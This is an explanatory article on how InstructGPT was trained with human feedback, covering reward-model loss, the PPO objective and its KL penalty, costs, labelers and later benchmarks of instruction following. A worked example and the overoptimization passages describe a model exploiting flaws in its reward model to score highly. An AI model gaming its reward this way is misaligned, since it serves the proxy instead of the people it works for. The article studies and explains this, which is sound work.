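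To collect training data, Ouyang and colleagues showed each labeler between four and nine responses to the same prompt. Most responses came from supervised models, and some came from models already trained with reinforcement learning. The labeler rated each response separately and then ranked them all. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so four responses give six comparisons and nine give 36. Before the researchers dropped ties, the 33,207 training prompts yielded at least 199,000 comparisons.

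For a prompt x, let y_w be the response that the labeler preferred in a pair and y_l the other one. The reward model r learns by minimising:

loss = −[2 / (K(K − 1))] × sum over all pairs of log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns the difference between two responses' rewards into a predicted probability that a labeler will prefer the first response. Christiano and colleagues compared this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

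| Difference in reward | Predicted preference for the higher-scoring response | Loss if the labeler agrees | Loss if the labeler disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

Suppose a labeler ranks four responses from best to worst, and the reward model scores them 2, 1, 0 and −1. Three of the six pairs differ by 1, two by 2 and one by 3, so the average loss is (3 × 0.31 + 2 × 0.13 + 0.05) / 6, or about 0.21.

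The loss also penalizes overconfidence. If labelers choose one kind of response over another in 73 of 100 cases, a reward difference of 1 gives an average loss of 0.58, while a difference of 3 gives 0.86. The loss is lowest when the probability the reward model assigns to a choice matches how often labelers make it.

Ouyang and colleagues first shuffled all the comparisons together, but the reward model overfitted in a single pass because the same response appeared in many of them. They then processed all the comparisons from one ranking at once. This prevented the overfitting and also saved computation, because the model had to score each response only once.

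Only differences between rewards affect the loss, so adding 10 to every reward would not change it. The researchers shifted the rewards so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged zero. A positive reward therefore means the model rates a response above the average demonstration.

OpenAI trained InstructGPT at three sizes, 1.3B, 6B and 175B, but used one 6B reward model for all of them. A 175B reward model could reach a lower loss, but its training was less stable and it would have greatly increased the compute needed for reinforcement learning. In early experiments, 6B reward models led to equally good final models. Using one reward model also made it easier to compare the three sizes, because the same model scored all their outputs.

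The 1.3B model thus learned from a reward model more than four times its size, and the 175B model from one about 1/29 its size. Judging a response apparently took fewer parameters than writing one, at least when judging meant predicting these labelers' choices. The reward model correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by the labelers who had supplied its training data, which is about the rate at which two labelers agreed with each other.

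### Training against the reward

In reinforcement learning, a model tries things out and learns from the resulting rewards. In each trial here, the model wrote one response to a customer's prompt, and the reward model scored it. Ouyang and colleagues ran 256,000 trials on about 31,000 prompts, so the model answered each prompt about eight times. Some prompts contained earlier turns of a chat, but the reward model scored only the new response.

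The model's parameters change during this training to increase:

objective = average of [r(x, y) − β log(π_RL(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x))] + γ × average of [log π_RL(z)]

The first average is over customers' prompts x and the model's responses y. The second is over passages z from GPT-3's original training data. π_RL is the probability that the model in training assigns to a text, and π_SFT is the probability that the two-epoch supervised model, which stays fixed, assigns to it.

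The reward, r(x, y), favours responses that labelers would probably like.

The next term penalizes the new model for drifting from the supervised model. It grows when the new model makes a response much more probable than the supervised model did. Its average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The coefficient β, which Ouyang and colleagues set to 0.02, controls the strength of the penalty.

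The last term, whose coefficient γ was 27.8, rewards the model for continuing to predict ordinary text well. The researchers added it because reinforcement learning had lowered performance on some standard language tests, a decline known as the alignment tax. They used eight passages of pretraining text for every trial, which doubled the training time. γ and the penalty's coefficient multiply quantities on different scales, so the size of γ does not make this term more important than the penalty.

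An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes the changes. It uses another 6B model, the value function, which starts as a copy of the reward model and learns to predict the score a response will receive. If a response scores better than predicted, PPO makes its tokens more probable, and if it scores worse, less probable. PPO also limits how much each update can change the model. Ouyang and colleagues chose a setting under which raising or lowering a token's probability by more than 20% in one update brings no further benefit.

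### One response through the objective

Suppose a customer asks for a two-paragraph story about a wise frog. The table gives invented numbers for two possible responses, each 100 tokens long. The first is a good story. The second contains flowery phrases that the reward model scores too highly, perhaps because the rankings included few responses like it.

| | Good story | Story that exploits the reward model |
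|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Log probability under the model in training | −80 | −95 |
| Log probability under the supervised model | −95 | −155 |
| Difference between the log probabilities | 15 | 60 |
| Penalty (0.02 × the difference) | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Reward minus penalty | 1.2 | 0.8 |

The good story has become e^15, or about 3.3 million, times as probable as it was under the supervised model, though each of its 100 tokens has become only about 1.16 times as probable on average. The penalty subtracts only 0.3 from its reward. The second story's tokens have become 1.82 times as probable on average, and its penalty of 1.2 is larger than its advantage in reward.

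If the value function had predicted 1.0 for this prompt, PPO would make the first story more probable and the second less so. In practice, the calculation works token by token. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which each token has its own share of the penalty and the reward comes at the end. A token whose probability has doubled incurs a penalty of 0.02 × log 2, or about 0.014.

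The example also shows why β matters. With β at zero, the second story would score higher, 2.0 to 1.5. With β at 2, the penalty on the good story would be 30, far more than any likely reward, so the model would score best by hardly changing. Ouyang and colleagues found that people gave poor ratings to models trained with either value, and that values of about 0.01 to 0.02 worked best.

Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It encourages the model to keep producing varied responses, and it keeps those responses similar to the ones the reward model was trained on. They also tested what happens when the penalty is too weak. As they trained summarising models harder against a reward model, people liked the summaries more at first, then less. Eventually, people preferred the summaries that the reward model scored lower.

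Stopping training sooner may achieve everything the penalty does. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a second reward model stood in for human judgement, and its scores depended on how far the trained model had moved from its starting point, not on the strength of the penalty. According to the paper, this result could be sensitive to the training settings. If it holds more widely, training InstructGPT without the penalty (β = 0) may have failed because the model moved too far from its starting point over 256,000 trials.

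### What a preference can teach that a demonstration cannot

The two kinds of training change a model in different ways. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, compare them by the weight that each gives to a token when it adjusts the model:

supervised fine-tuning: weight = 1, for every token of a demonstration

reinforcement learning: weight = r(x, y) − β log(π_RL(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x)), for every token of the model's own response

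The supervised weight is always positive, so a demonstration can only make the model more likely to write similar text. The reinforcement learning weight can be negative, particularly after subtracting the value function's prediction, so the model can also learn to avoid something it tends to do. If a supervised model often adds an unwanted third paragraph, that paragraph never appears in the demonstrations it trains on. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the paragraph, gets a low score and becomes less likely to write it again.

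Supervised training also gives the same weight to trivial and serious errors. If a user asks for no more than two paragraphs and the demonstration has 200 tokens, stopping after the second paragraph is only one of those tokens, and it has the same weight in the loss as the choice between "big" and "large". A labeler, however, can rank a three-paragraph response last for its length alone. This is a good reason to expect preferences to help with constraints, although a single score does not show which part of the response was at fault. For constraints that a program can check, developers later replaced the reward model's score with the program's result.

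Demonstrations also contain mistakes. One prompt asked for two bullet points about a passage on unemployment, each with a capital letter and a full stop. The labeler followed the format but wrote that jobless claims had risen from 860,000, when the figure in the passage was 866,000. Supervised training would make the whole response more probable, including the wrong figure.

People can also judge some things that they cannot produce. Christiano and colleagues pointed out that someone may recognise the behaviour they want from a robot with many joints without being able to demonstrate it. Similarly, a labeler who cannot write a good poem may still be able to choose the better of two. Preferences are therefore limited by what labelers can recognise rather than by how well they can write.

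Experiments before InstructGPT support this. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) trained game-playing programs on both demonstrations and preferences. In seven of nine games, these programs beat a version that only imitated people, and in two games they played better than humans. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, people preferred summaries from a 1.3B model trained on human preferences to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large.

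The summarising result was an early sign that human feedback could make up for a large difference in model size, but the comparison has weaknesses. Reddit users wrote the human summaries and may not have taken much care over them. Stiennon and colleagues could not afford an equally expensive set of high-quality demonstrations, so they could not separate the benefit of preferences from that of better data. The models trained on feedback also wrote longer summaries, which explained about a third of their advantage over supervised models at 6.7B parameters.

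Length is also a known weakness of the reward models. When labelers improved a summary by making it shorter, the 6.7B reward model scored the new version higher only 63% of the time, while other people preferred it 76% of the time. A model trained to maximize such scores may learn to write more than the user wanted.

### The models that customers used

The InstructGPT models that OpenAI first offered to customers were not trained with the reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) described in the paper. A footnote in OpenAI's announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), mentions a "similar but slightly different training method", but few readers seem to have noticed. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how its author attributed one model's odd behaviour to RLHF for months, in conversations with dozens of people,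 without anyone objecting that OpenAI had not used it.

According to *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023), OpenAI trained text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 with a method called FeedME, which is supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model responses that labelers had rated 7 out of 7. For the next version, text-davinci-003, OpenAI used PPO and a reward model. *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) gives the same account of text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, based on OpenAI's own index.

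FeedME uses human judgements only to choose which responses the model learns to copy. It excludes a response rated 6 as well as one rated 2, so the model does not learn directly from its failures. Any study that tested "InstructGPT" through OpenAI's service in early 2022 may therefore show the effect of training on carefully selected examples rather than of RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues' own results are for models trained with the full method.

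### What the training cost

Ouyang and colleagues measured computation in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for one day, or about 8.6 × 10^19 operations.

| Training of a 175B model | Petaflop/s-days | Share of GPT-3's original training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's original training | 3,640 | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.9 | 0.13% |
| Reinforcement learning with pretraining text | 60 | 1.6% |

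*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that GPT-3 was originally trained on 300 billion tokens. OpenAI argued that tuning with less than 2% of the original computation and data could teach few new abilities and mostly "unlocks" those GPT-3 already had. This argument anticipated the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. The small amount of computation does not prove it, since a little training on the right data could teach something new, but later experiments on untuned models support much of it.

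PPO also needs a lot of memory. Wang and colleagues note that it keeps four models loaded: the one being trained, the fixed supervised model, the reward model and the value function. For InstructGPT 175B, these had about 362 billion parameters in total. For the 1.3B version, they had 14.6 billion, of which the reward model and value function accounted for 12 billion. Training a small model this way therefore took far more memory than its size suggests, although using it afterwards did not.

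Stiennon and colleagues' project also needed thousands of hours of labelers' time for summaries alone. They expected preferences to be most worthwhile for tasks where good demonstrations take a lot of skill or time to write.

### Whose preferences the model learned

About 40 labelers produced the rankings. Of the 19 who answered a voluntary survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three-quarters were under 35. The researchers also shaped the results by writing the labelers' instructions and answering their questions in a shared chat room. OpenAI's customers shaped them too by supplying most of the prompts. For most of the project, those customers came from a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees, which biased the list towards the employees' own networks.

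Some of InstructGPT's habits may reflect the researchers' instructions to labelers. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the 175B model replied that nobody could predict this accurately and listed several factors before giving possible outcomes. Ouyang and colleagues suspected this was because they had told labelers to value responses that admit uncertainty. Labelers may have ranked hedged answers higher, and the reward model would then have learned to score them higher too.

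The labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. That rate would be expected if they all shared one view of what makes a good response but each independently made mistakes about 16% of the time (0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73). Most comparisons had only one labeler, so the researchers could not correct mistakes by majority vote, but a reward model can average out many of them across a large dataset.

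Real differences in taste are a harder problem, because if some labelers like brief answers and others like detailed ones, the reward model learns a compromise that may suit neither group. To test whether the reward models could predict the preferences of people who hadn't supplied their training data, Ouyang and colleagues divided the labelers into five groups, trained the models on four and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was only slightly lower for the fifth group, at 69.6% compared with 72.4% for the groups used in training. However, the fifth group had passed the same screening test and followed the same instructions, so this is much better evidence about similar contractors than about users in general.

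## How much of the size gap did human feedback close?

Human feedback more than made up for a hundredfold difference in size on everyday requests from OpenAI's customers, where labelers preferred the 1.3B InstructGPT's responses to those of GPT-3 175B. But this compares a tuned small model with an untuned large one. When both sizes had the same training, the large model was still well ahead on several tests, and the training had widened the gap on one of them.

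### The comparison with GPT-3

Ouyang and colleagues scored each of their models by how often labelers preferred its responses to those of a 175B model tuned only on demonstrations. They chose this baseline because it performed near the middle of the group. They also tuned GPT-3 175B on FLAN's and T0's public datasets to see whether those worked as well as their own data.

| Compared with InstructGPT 175B | Labelers preferred InstructGPT |
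|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B | 85% |
| GPT-3 175B with a few-shot prompt | 71% |
| GPT-3 175B tuned on demonstrations | 73% |
| GPT-3 175B tuned on FLAN's data | 78% |
| GPT-3 175B tuned on T0's data | 79% |

The margins of error are between 2 and 4 percentage points. The 1.3B InstructGPT also beat GPT-3 175B when GPT-3 had the few-shot prompt.

The test could have favoured InstructGPT in two ways. First, customers had written the prompts for earlier InstructGPT models, so the researchers repeated the comparison with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. The results were similar, although InstructGPT did slightly worse at the larger sizes. Second, the labelers who judged the responses had also supplied the training data. A separate group from the same two companies, who had not supplied training data or taken the screening test, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original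 labelers did.

### Prompting, demonstrations and rankings

Some of InstructGPT's lead over GPT-3 came from giving GPT-3 only the instruction. Two of the researchers competed to find a better prompt. Each spent an hour with GPT-3 and submitted two passages to place before the user's request, and they chose the passage that led to the highest reward model score. With it, and without further training, GPT-3 175B won 29% of comparisons with InstructGPT 175B, up from 15%. This fits the view that tuning partly brings out an ability the base model already has.

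Labelers preferred the models tuned on demonstrations to GPT-3 with the few-shot prompt, and they preferred the models trained with reinforcement learning to both. Mixing pretraining text into the reinforcement learning made little difference to the labelers' preferences.

The supervised model learned from demonstrations for only about 13,000 prompts, but 70% of the time labelers preferred it to the FLAN version, which had trained on about 900,000 examples. Ouyang and colleagues attributed this to the demonstrations being much closer to what customers asked for. A developer with a small model could therefore gain more from a few thousand suitable examples than from a much larger public collection.

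The win rates make the order of the steps clear, but not how much of the improvement came from each, because they don't combine neatly. InstructGPT beat the supervised model with odds of about 2.8 to 1, and the supervised model beat the FLAN version with odds of about 2.4 to 1. If win rates worked like chess ratings, these odds would multiply, and InstructGPT would have beaten the FLAN version with odds of 6.5 to 1, or 87% of the time. The actual figure was 78%.

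### Preferences and constraints

A labeler can prefer a response that breaks the instruction if the other response is worse. About three-quarters of the prompts also had no explicit constraint, so the overall preference rate is a poor measure of how well a model follows constraints. For example, a small tuned model that won 60% of comparisons on prompts without constraints and only 40% on the rest would still win 55% overall (0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40%).

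The labelers' yes-or-no ratings are more direct evidence. InstructGPT followed explicit constraints, such as a limit of two paragraphs, more often than GPT-3 did, and it less often failed to do the task it was given. When the response was supposed to use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT added other information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

However, the main results combine all three model sizes because there were too few ratings to separate them reliably. A chart in the appendix splits them by size, with fewer ratings behind each result. The combined figures show that tuning made the models follow constraints better on average, but not that the 1.3B InstructGPT followed them better than GPT-3 175B, which is what closing the gap would mean here.

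Ouyang and colleagues noticed that even the 175B InstructGPT did worse when a request had more than one explicit constraint, such as a request for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France. It also struggled with some single constraints, such as writing a summary in a set number of sentences. They observed these failures while using the model and did not measure how common they were.

### Truthfulness at three sizes

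TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as the belief that coughing can stop a heart attack. The table shows the share of answers that models trained to judge truthfulness rated as true.

| True answers (%) | 1.3B | 6B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 31.2 | 22.0 | 28.4 |
| Supervised tuning | 32.4 | 43.6 | 51.5 |
| Reinforcement learning without pretraining text | 54.6 | 58.6 | 75.5 |
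| Reinforcement learning with pretraining text (the final InstructGPT) | 29.7 | 47.6 | 71.2 |

On this test, human feedback created a gap in truthfulness between the largest and smallest models. Before tuning, the largest model was no more truthful than the smallest, but the final versions were more than 40 points apart. The 175B model's score rose by 43 points, while the 1.3B model's fell by 1.5, which is within the range of chance for 817 questions.

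Without added pretraining text, the 1.3B model scored 54.6%, nearly twice as high as GPT-3 175B, so a model of that size could learn to be more truthful. Adding the text, which was meant to repair losses on other tests, lowered the score by 25 points for the 1.3B model, 11 for the 6B model and 4 for the 175B model. Web text repeats many of the misconceptions in the test, and a small model may have less room to keep predicting such text while learning to answer differently. The experiment did not test this explanation, but it shows that the final 1.3B model's low score came partly from a training choice and not only from its size.

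A model can also score well on truthfulness by avoiding the question, since "I have no comment" counts as true. When only answers that are both true and informative count, the 1.3B model improved from 19.3% to 28.5%, and the 175B model from 25.1% to 68.9%.

### Polite and offensive completions

Ouyang and colleagues also measured toxicity by having the models complete thousands of sentences. In one condition, the models were instructed to be polite, respectful and unbiased, and in another, to use "maximally biased and offensive language". An automatic classifier scored the toxicity of each completion from 0 to 1. The difference between a model's average scores in these two conditions also indicates how much the instruction changed what it wrote.

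| Difference in toxicity between the two instructions | 1.3B | 6B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Supervised tuning | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Final InstructGPT | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.20 |

GPT-3 wrote much the same kind of text whichever instruction it received, and supervised tuning hardly changed this. Reinforcement learning made a large difference to the 6B and 175B models but only a small one to the 1.3B model. The 6B model adapted more than the 175B model, so adaptation did not keep increasing with size. An advantage of this test for measuring obedience is that both instructions apply to the same sentences, although obeying the offensive one would be undesirable in a product.

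### Removing a word and changing nothing else

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, tested whether models could follow more exact instructions. They generated sentences with up to ten offensive words and told the models to remove between one and three of them, leaving the rest unchanged. In one example, the sentence calls someone a jerk, a nice person and an idiot, and the model has to remove only "jerk". A response counted as correct only if it matched the expected sentence exactly.

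| Exact matches (%) | About 350M | About 1.3B | About 6.7B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 8.7 | 38.5 |
| InstructGPT models from OpenAI's service | 1.6 | 2.5 | 5.4 | 35.6 |

The smaller tuned models almost always failed, and the tuned 6.7B model did worse than the untuned 6.7B model. At 175B, the difference between the tuned and untuned models was small enough to be due to chance. People preferred a 1.3B model's responses to GPT-3 175B's, but the smaller model would have needed to improve enormously to match GPT-3 175B on this task.

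These figures test supervised tuning, however, not reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) reported the experiment again with very similar results, and identified the tuned models as FeedME models, which OpenAI had trained by supervised tuning without a reward model. This tuning did little to improve exact editing, with scores about one point higher at the two smallest sizes and about three points lower at the two largest. Full InstructGPT training might have done better.

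All-or-nothing scoring also makes the difference between sizes look more abrupt, since a model that removed the right word but miscopied another gets no credit. The prompt suited a base model because it described the ideal text and then supplied its opening words for the model to continue. That may be why GPT-3 did as well as the tuned models here but not on customers' requests.

### What the training cost on other tests

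Ouyang and colleagues found an alignment tax, or loss of performance on other tasks, on several public tests. These include SQuADv2, which asks questions about a paragraph, and DROP, whose questions also require steps such as counting or comparing numbers. Both use F1, which here measures word overlap between the answer and a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100. The table gives the change in F1 from GPT-3 of the same size.

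| Change in F1 | Supervised tuning | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SQuADv2 without examples* | | | |
| 1.3B | −15.1 | −6.6 | −6.5 |
| 6B | −12.1 | −11.2 | −11.4 |
| 175B | −6.6 | −20.6 | −4.5 |
| *SQuADv2 with examples* | | | |
| 1.3B | −12.2 | −10.8 | −0.5 |
| 6B | −8.4 | −10.0 | +1.5 |
| 175B | −3.9 | −17.8 | +0.2 |
| *DROP without examples* | | | |
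| 1.3B | −4.4 | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| 6B | −6.7 | −7.6 | −9.3 |
| 175B | −11.7 | −14.5 | −12.3 |
| *DROP with examples* | | | |
| 1.3B | −1.6 | −3.8 | −1.5 |
| 6B | +0.9 | −3.0 | −0.7 |
| 175B | +0.6 | −7.5 | −1.9 |

Reinforcement learning without pretraining text lowered the 175B model's scores the most in all four comparisons, so the losses were not limited to small models. Supervised tuning lowered the smaller models' scores more on SQuADv2, but it lowered the largest model's score more on DROP without examples.

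The pretraining text restored most of the lost performance when the prompt contained examples. Without examples, it restored the 175B model's performance on SQuADv2 but did not help the two smaller models, and it helped little on DROP at any size. The researchers also tried to restore the 1.3B model's performance by strengthening the penalty for moving away from its starting point. Even with a penalty 100 times the usual strength, the model's scores did not fully recover, and its responses earned much lower rewards.

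Some of the loss may reflect a change in style rather than ability. For one DROP question about which age group was the second largest, the reference answer is "25 to 44". A tuned model that gave this answer in a full sentence would be right but lose about half its score for the extra words. Examples in the prompt show the expected style, which could explain why scores recovered so much better with them.

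### Small models lost and large models gained

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found a much clearer effect of size. They trained Anthropic's models on people's choices between two responses, without a supervised stage like InstructGPT's. They averaged the models' accuracy on seven tests, most of which used multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, science and common sense.

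When the prompt contained no examples, the training lowered the small models' scores and raised those of the 13B and 52B models. With examples, the large models did about as well as before. The researchers called the losses "alignment taxes" and the gains "alignment bonuses". They saw the same pattern in programming, where the feedback improved the large models' code even though the feedback contained almost no code. That gain was modest, and a suitable prompt improved the untuned 52B code model slightly more.

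Bai and colleagues suggested that larger models lose less of what they already know when they learn something new, as earlier research had found. They also noted that two features of the experiment may have favoured large models. Most of the human feedback was on responses from 52B models, so the small models learned from judgements of text unlike their own. The multiple-choice format, which lists all the options in the question, tends to help large models and hurt small ones.

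Anthropic's large models improved without added pretraining text, which is hard to reconcile with InstructGPT, whose largest model lost the most without it. The choice of tests can't fully explain the difference, because both projects used HellaSwag, where a model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage. With no examples in the prompt, reinforcement learning alone lowered InstructGPT 175B's HellaSwag accuracy from 78.1% to 74.3%, and adding pretraining text raised it to 80.7%. The projects differed in both training and question format, so human feedback does not automatically improve a large model's scores.

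### Which models gain more from feedback?

Human feedback would narrow the size gap if small models gained more from it than large ones. *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) found this pattern in models of 9B, 32B and about 200B parameters. With reward models of the same size, the larger models improved less, mainly on reasoning tasks. This is probably because larger models already give better responses, which leaves the reward model less to correct. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes the same expectation.

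The gains were modest even for the 9B model. In one run, its average on five tests rose from 50.7 to 52.3, while its score on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell from 71.4 to 71.0. The reward model had also learned from answers marked right or wrong, so the study did not test human preferences alone. All three models were at least 9B, near the size at which the training stopped hurting the performance of Anthropic's models, so the study provides little evidence about models of 1B or 2B.

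Later training has made up for small size less easily on tasks with a definite right answer. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, gave instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models further training on school-level maths problems. The best method raised the 1.5B model's accuracy from 31% to 58%, but the 7B model scored 76% without the extra training. The 7B model is only about five times larger, whereas InstructGPT's 1.3B model had beaten a model more than 100 times its size. Labelers may reward a small model for attempting the right task in a suitable style, but an answer on a maths test earns credit only if it is correct.

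Formatting also affected these scores. Before the extra training, the 3B model scored only 11%, lower than the 1.5B model, because its answers often broke the format the scoring program expected. A more lenient program gave it 63%. Li attributes the large improvement from 3B to 7B to size, but much of it may come from better formatting rather than better maths.

### The tax since 2022

The same experiment found almost no alignment tax. On three general tests, none of the methods changed the 1.5B model's average by more than 0.3 points, and at 7B the methods differed by only 0.7 points. But these models had already been instruction-tuned, and their extra training was short and narrow. A developer who starts with a base model may see larger drops in these scores.

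*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes an attempt to shape a model's behaviour earlier, through the text it learns from in pretraining. The method lowered average scores on standard tests by 2 to 4 percentage points.

A model's average loss in accuracy can be much smaller than its loss on a particular task. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained a 4B model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses about companies' financial filings and tested it on three tasks. Accuracy fell by 0.55 points on extracting details from a passage, 3.5 on writing a structured command for a search tool, and 30 on sorting requests into categories and replying with only the category's name. The average loss was about 11 points.

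The task that suffered most was the one that called for the shortest answer. Yuan considers it a possible explanation that most of the preferred responses in the training data were long pieces of analysis, though three tasks are too few to establish this. The training also included a term that kept the preferred responses probable, but this kind of safeguard does not protect every task. Training a small model to write answers that people like could make it worse at returning one label and nothing else.

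The results also depend on how the answers are scored. Partway through the training, the model's accuracy at extracting details was 62% under a strict scoring program, but 99% under one that accepted "1" in place of "Item 1". With only the strict score, a harmless change of format would have looked like a large loss of ability.

The size of the alignment tax also depends on the starting point. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as the model's score before any tuning minus its score afterwards. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) measures the drop in score from a reference model, averaged over several tests. On SQuADv2 with no examples in the prompt, the 1.3B InstructGPT model trained with reinforcement learning scored 6.6 points below GPT-3 but 8.5 points above the supervised model, so the result counts as a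 tax if the starting point is GPT-3 and a gain if it is the supervised model.

Researchers are still working on remedies. These two papers propose limiting how far training can disturb existing abilities and choosing preference data that does less damage. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) lists another way to reduce forgetting, which is to average a model's parameters from before and after tuning.

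Canale's review of earlier work concludes that the tax shrank with size in the model families researchers had studied, but the evidence is limited, and InstructGPT's results from training without pretraining text do not fit that conclusion well. Canale also proposes measuring the tax after training each model to the same standard of behaviour. InstructGPT's three sizes were instead trained for the same number of trials. If a large model reaches the standard sooner, it could stop training sooner and lose less performance, but a comparison after equal training would miss that advantage.

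## How well do small models follow instructions now?

The best models of about 4B parameters now score close to much larger ones on IFEval, the most widely used test of constraints that a program can check. They fall further behind when the constraints are unfamiliar or the instructions are not in English. Training on a wide range of constraints closes much of this gap, but it can also teach a model to write useless answers that meet every constraint.

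### IFEval in English and other languages

Each IFEval prompt contains up to three constraints, drawn from only 25 types. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* reports that by 2025 many leading models scored above 80% on it, including some with as few as 2B parameters. With scores this high, IFEval no longer separates these models well.

Those scores are for English. *IndicIFEval* (Jayakumar, Khan and colleagues, 2026) translated the prompts into 14 Indic languages, including Hindi, Bengali and Tamil, and adapted some of them to Indian settings. Native speakers checked the translations and approved 321 prompts in every language. The table shows how often models met every constraint in these prompts.

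| Model | English (%) | Average of 14 Indic languages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.4 | 25.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 75.4 | 37.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.0 | 54.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.2 | 62.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.8 | 71.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 87.2 | 72.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 81.9 | 60.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.2 | 76.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.5 | 60.6 |
| GPT-5 | 95.0 | 88.9 |

In English, Qwen3-4B was about 2 points behind Qwen3-32B, a difference of seven prompts that could easily be chance. In the Indic languages, it was 18.5 points behind, while Qwen3-14B was less than 2 points behind.

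Gemma 3 4B did as well as Llama 3.1 70B in the Indic languages, although Llama was ahead in English. Training data can apparently make up for a seventeenfold difference in parameters.

The models also had trouble when a prompt in an Indic language asked for a reply in English, so at least part of the reason for their low scores in these languages must be difficulty acting on the instruction, not just writing the language badly. For Hindi, this kind of constraint had the largest gap from English prompts, at 28 points compared with 11 to 16 for other kinds of constraint. Models were also much better at avoiding forbidden words than at including required ones, perhaps because a reply can avoid a word by accident.

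### Constraints that models have not practised

High scores on IFEval do not carry over well to other constraints, even in English. IFBench tests 58 new types of constraint with 300 prompts based on real requests to a chatbot. One constraint requires two statements for every question, while others involve counting words or copying part of the prompt. When the benchmark came out in July 2025, leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%.

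*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* attributes this to overfitting on IFEval's 25 types of constraint. Developers' methods made overfitting likely. Nvidia, for example, has described generating training data for Nemotron-4 340B from IFEval's list of constraints. But the lower scores do not prove overfitting by themselves, because the researchers deliberately chose difficult constraints for IFBench.

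A comparison of models under 2B parameters gives better evidence. The developer of LFM2.5 ran the tests and published the results on Ollama, a site that distributes models.

| Model | IFEval (%) | IFBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 86.2 | 47.3 |
| Granite 4.0-1B | 79.6 | 21.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 73.7 | 21.3 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.3 | 20.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 52.4 | 15.9 |

Granite beat Gemma by 16 points on IFEval but by less than a point on IFBench. Overfitting to IFEval would produce this pattern, although models that score around 20% on IFBench may all be meeting only the easiest constraints. LFM2.5 did far better on both tests, so a model of this size can handle many unfamiliar constraints. Its IFBench score is close to those of much larger models a year earlier.

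Models of every size fail to follow some simple-looking instructions. *When Models Can't Follow* (Young, Gillins and Matthews, October 2025) tested 256 models, from under 1B to hundreds of billions of parameters, on 20 new prompts. The models passed 43.7% of the tests overall, but only 12% of those that involved manipulating strings of letters, such as reversing part of a word. Each category contained only a few prompts, so the percentages are rough. The low score on letter strings fits the earlier evidence that models struggle with single letters.

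### IFBench scores in 2026

Ai2 (2026), the research institute that created IFBench, published scores for leading models in May 2026, using results from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis. That company's *IFBench Benchmark* page now has Grok 4.3 in first place. Most of the scores for small models come from developers. Qwen, the Alibaba team that makes the Qwen models, reports results for its 4B and 9B models and has a separate page for its two smallest models. Liquid AI, which makes the LFM models, tested its 2.6B model against several competitors in August 2026.

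| Model | Parameters | IFBench (%) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | Not published | 83.3 | Artificial Analysis |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Not published | 77.2 | Ai2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Not published | 77.1 | Ai2 |
| GPT-5.5 | Not published | 75.9 | Ai2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120B | 69.0 | Qwen |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9B | 64.5 | Qwen |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4B | 59.2 | Qwen |
| LFM2.5-2.6B | 2.6B | 59.2 | Liquid AI |
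| Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | Not published | 54.3 to 58.6 | Ai2 |
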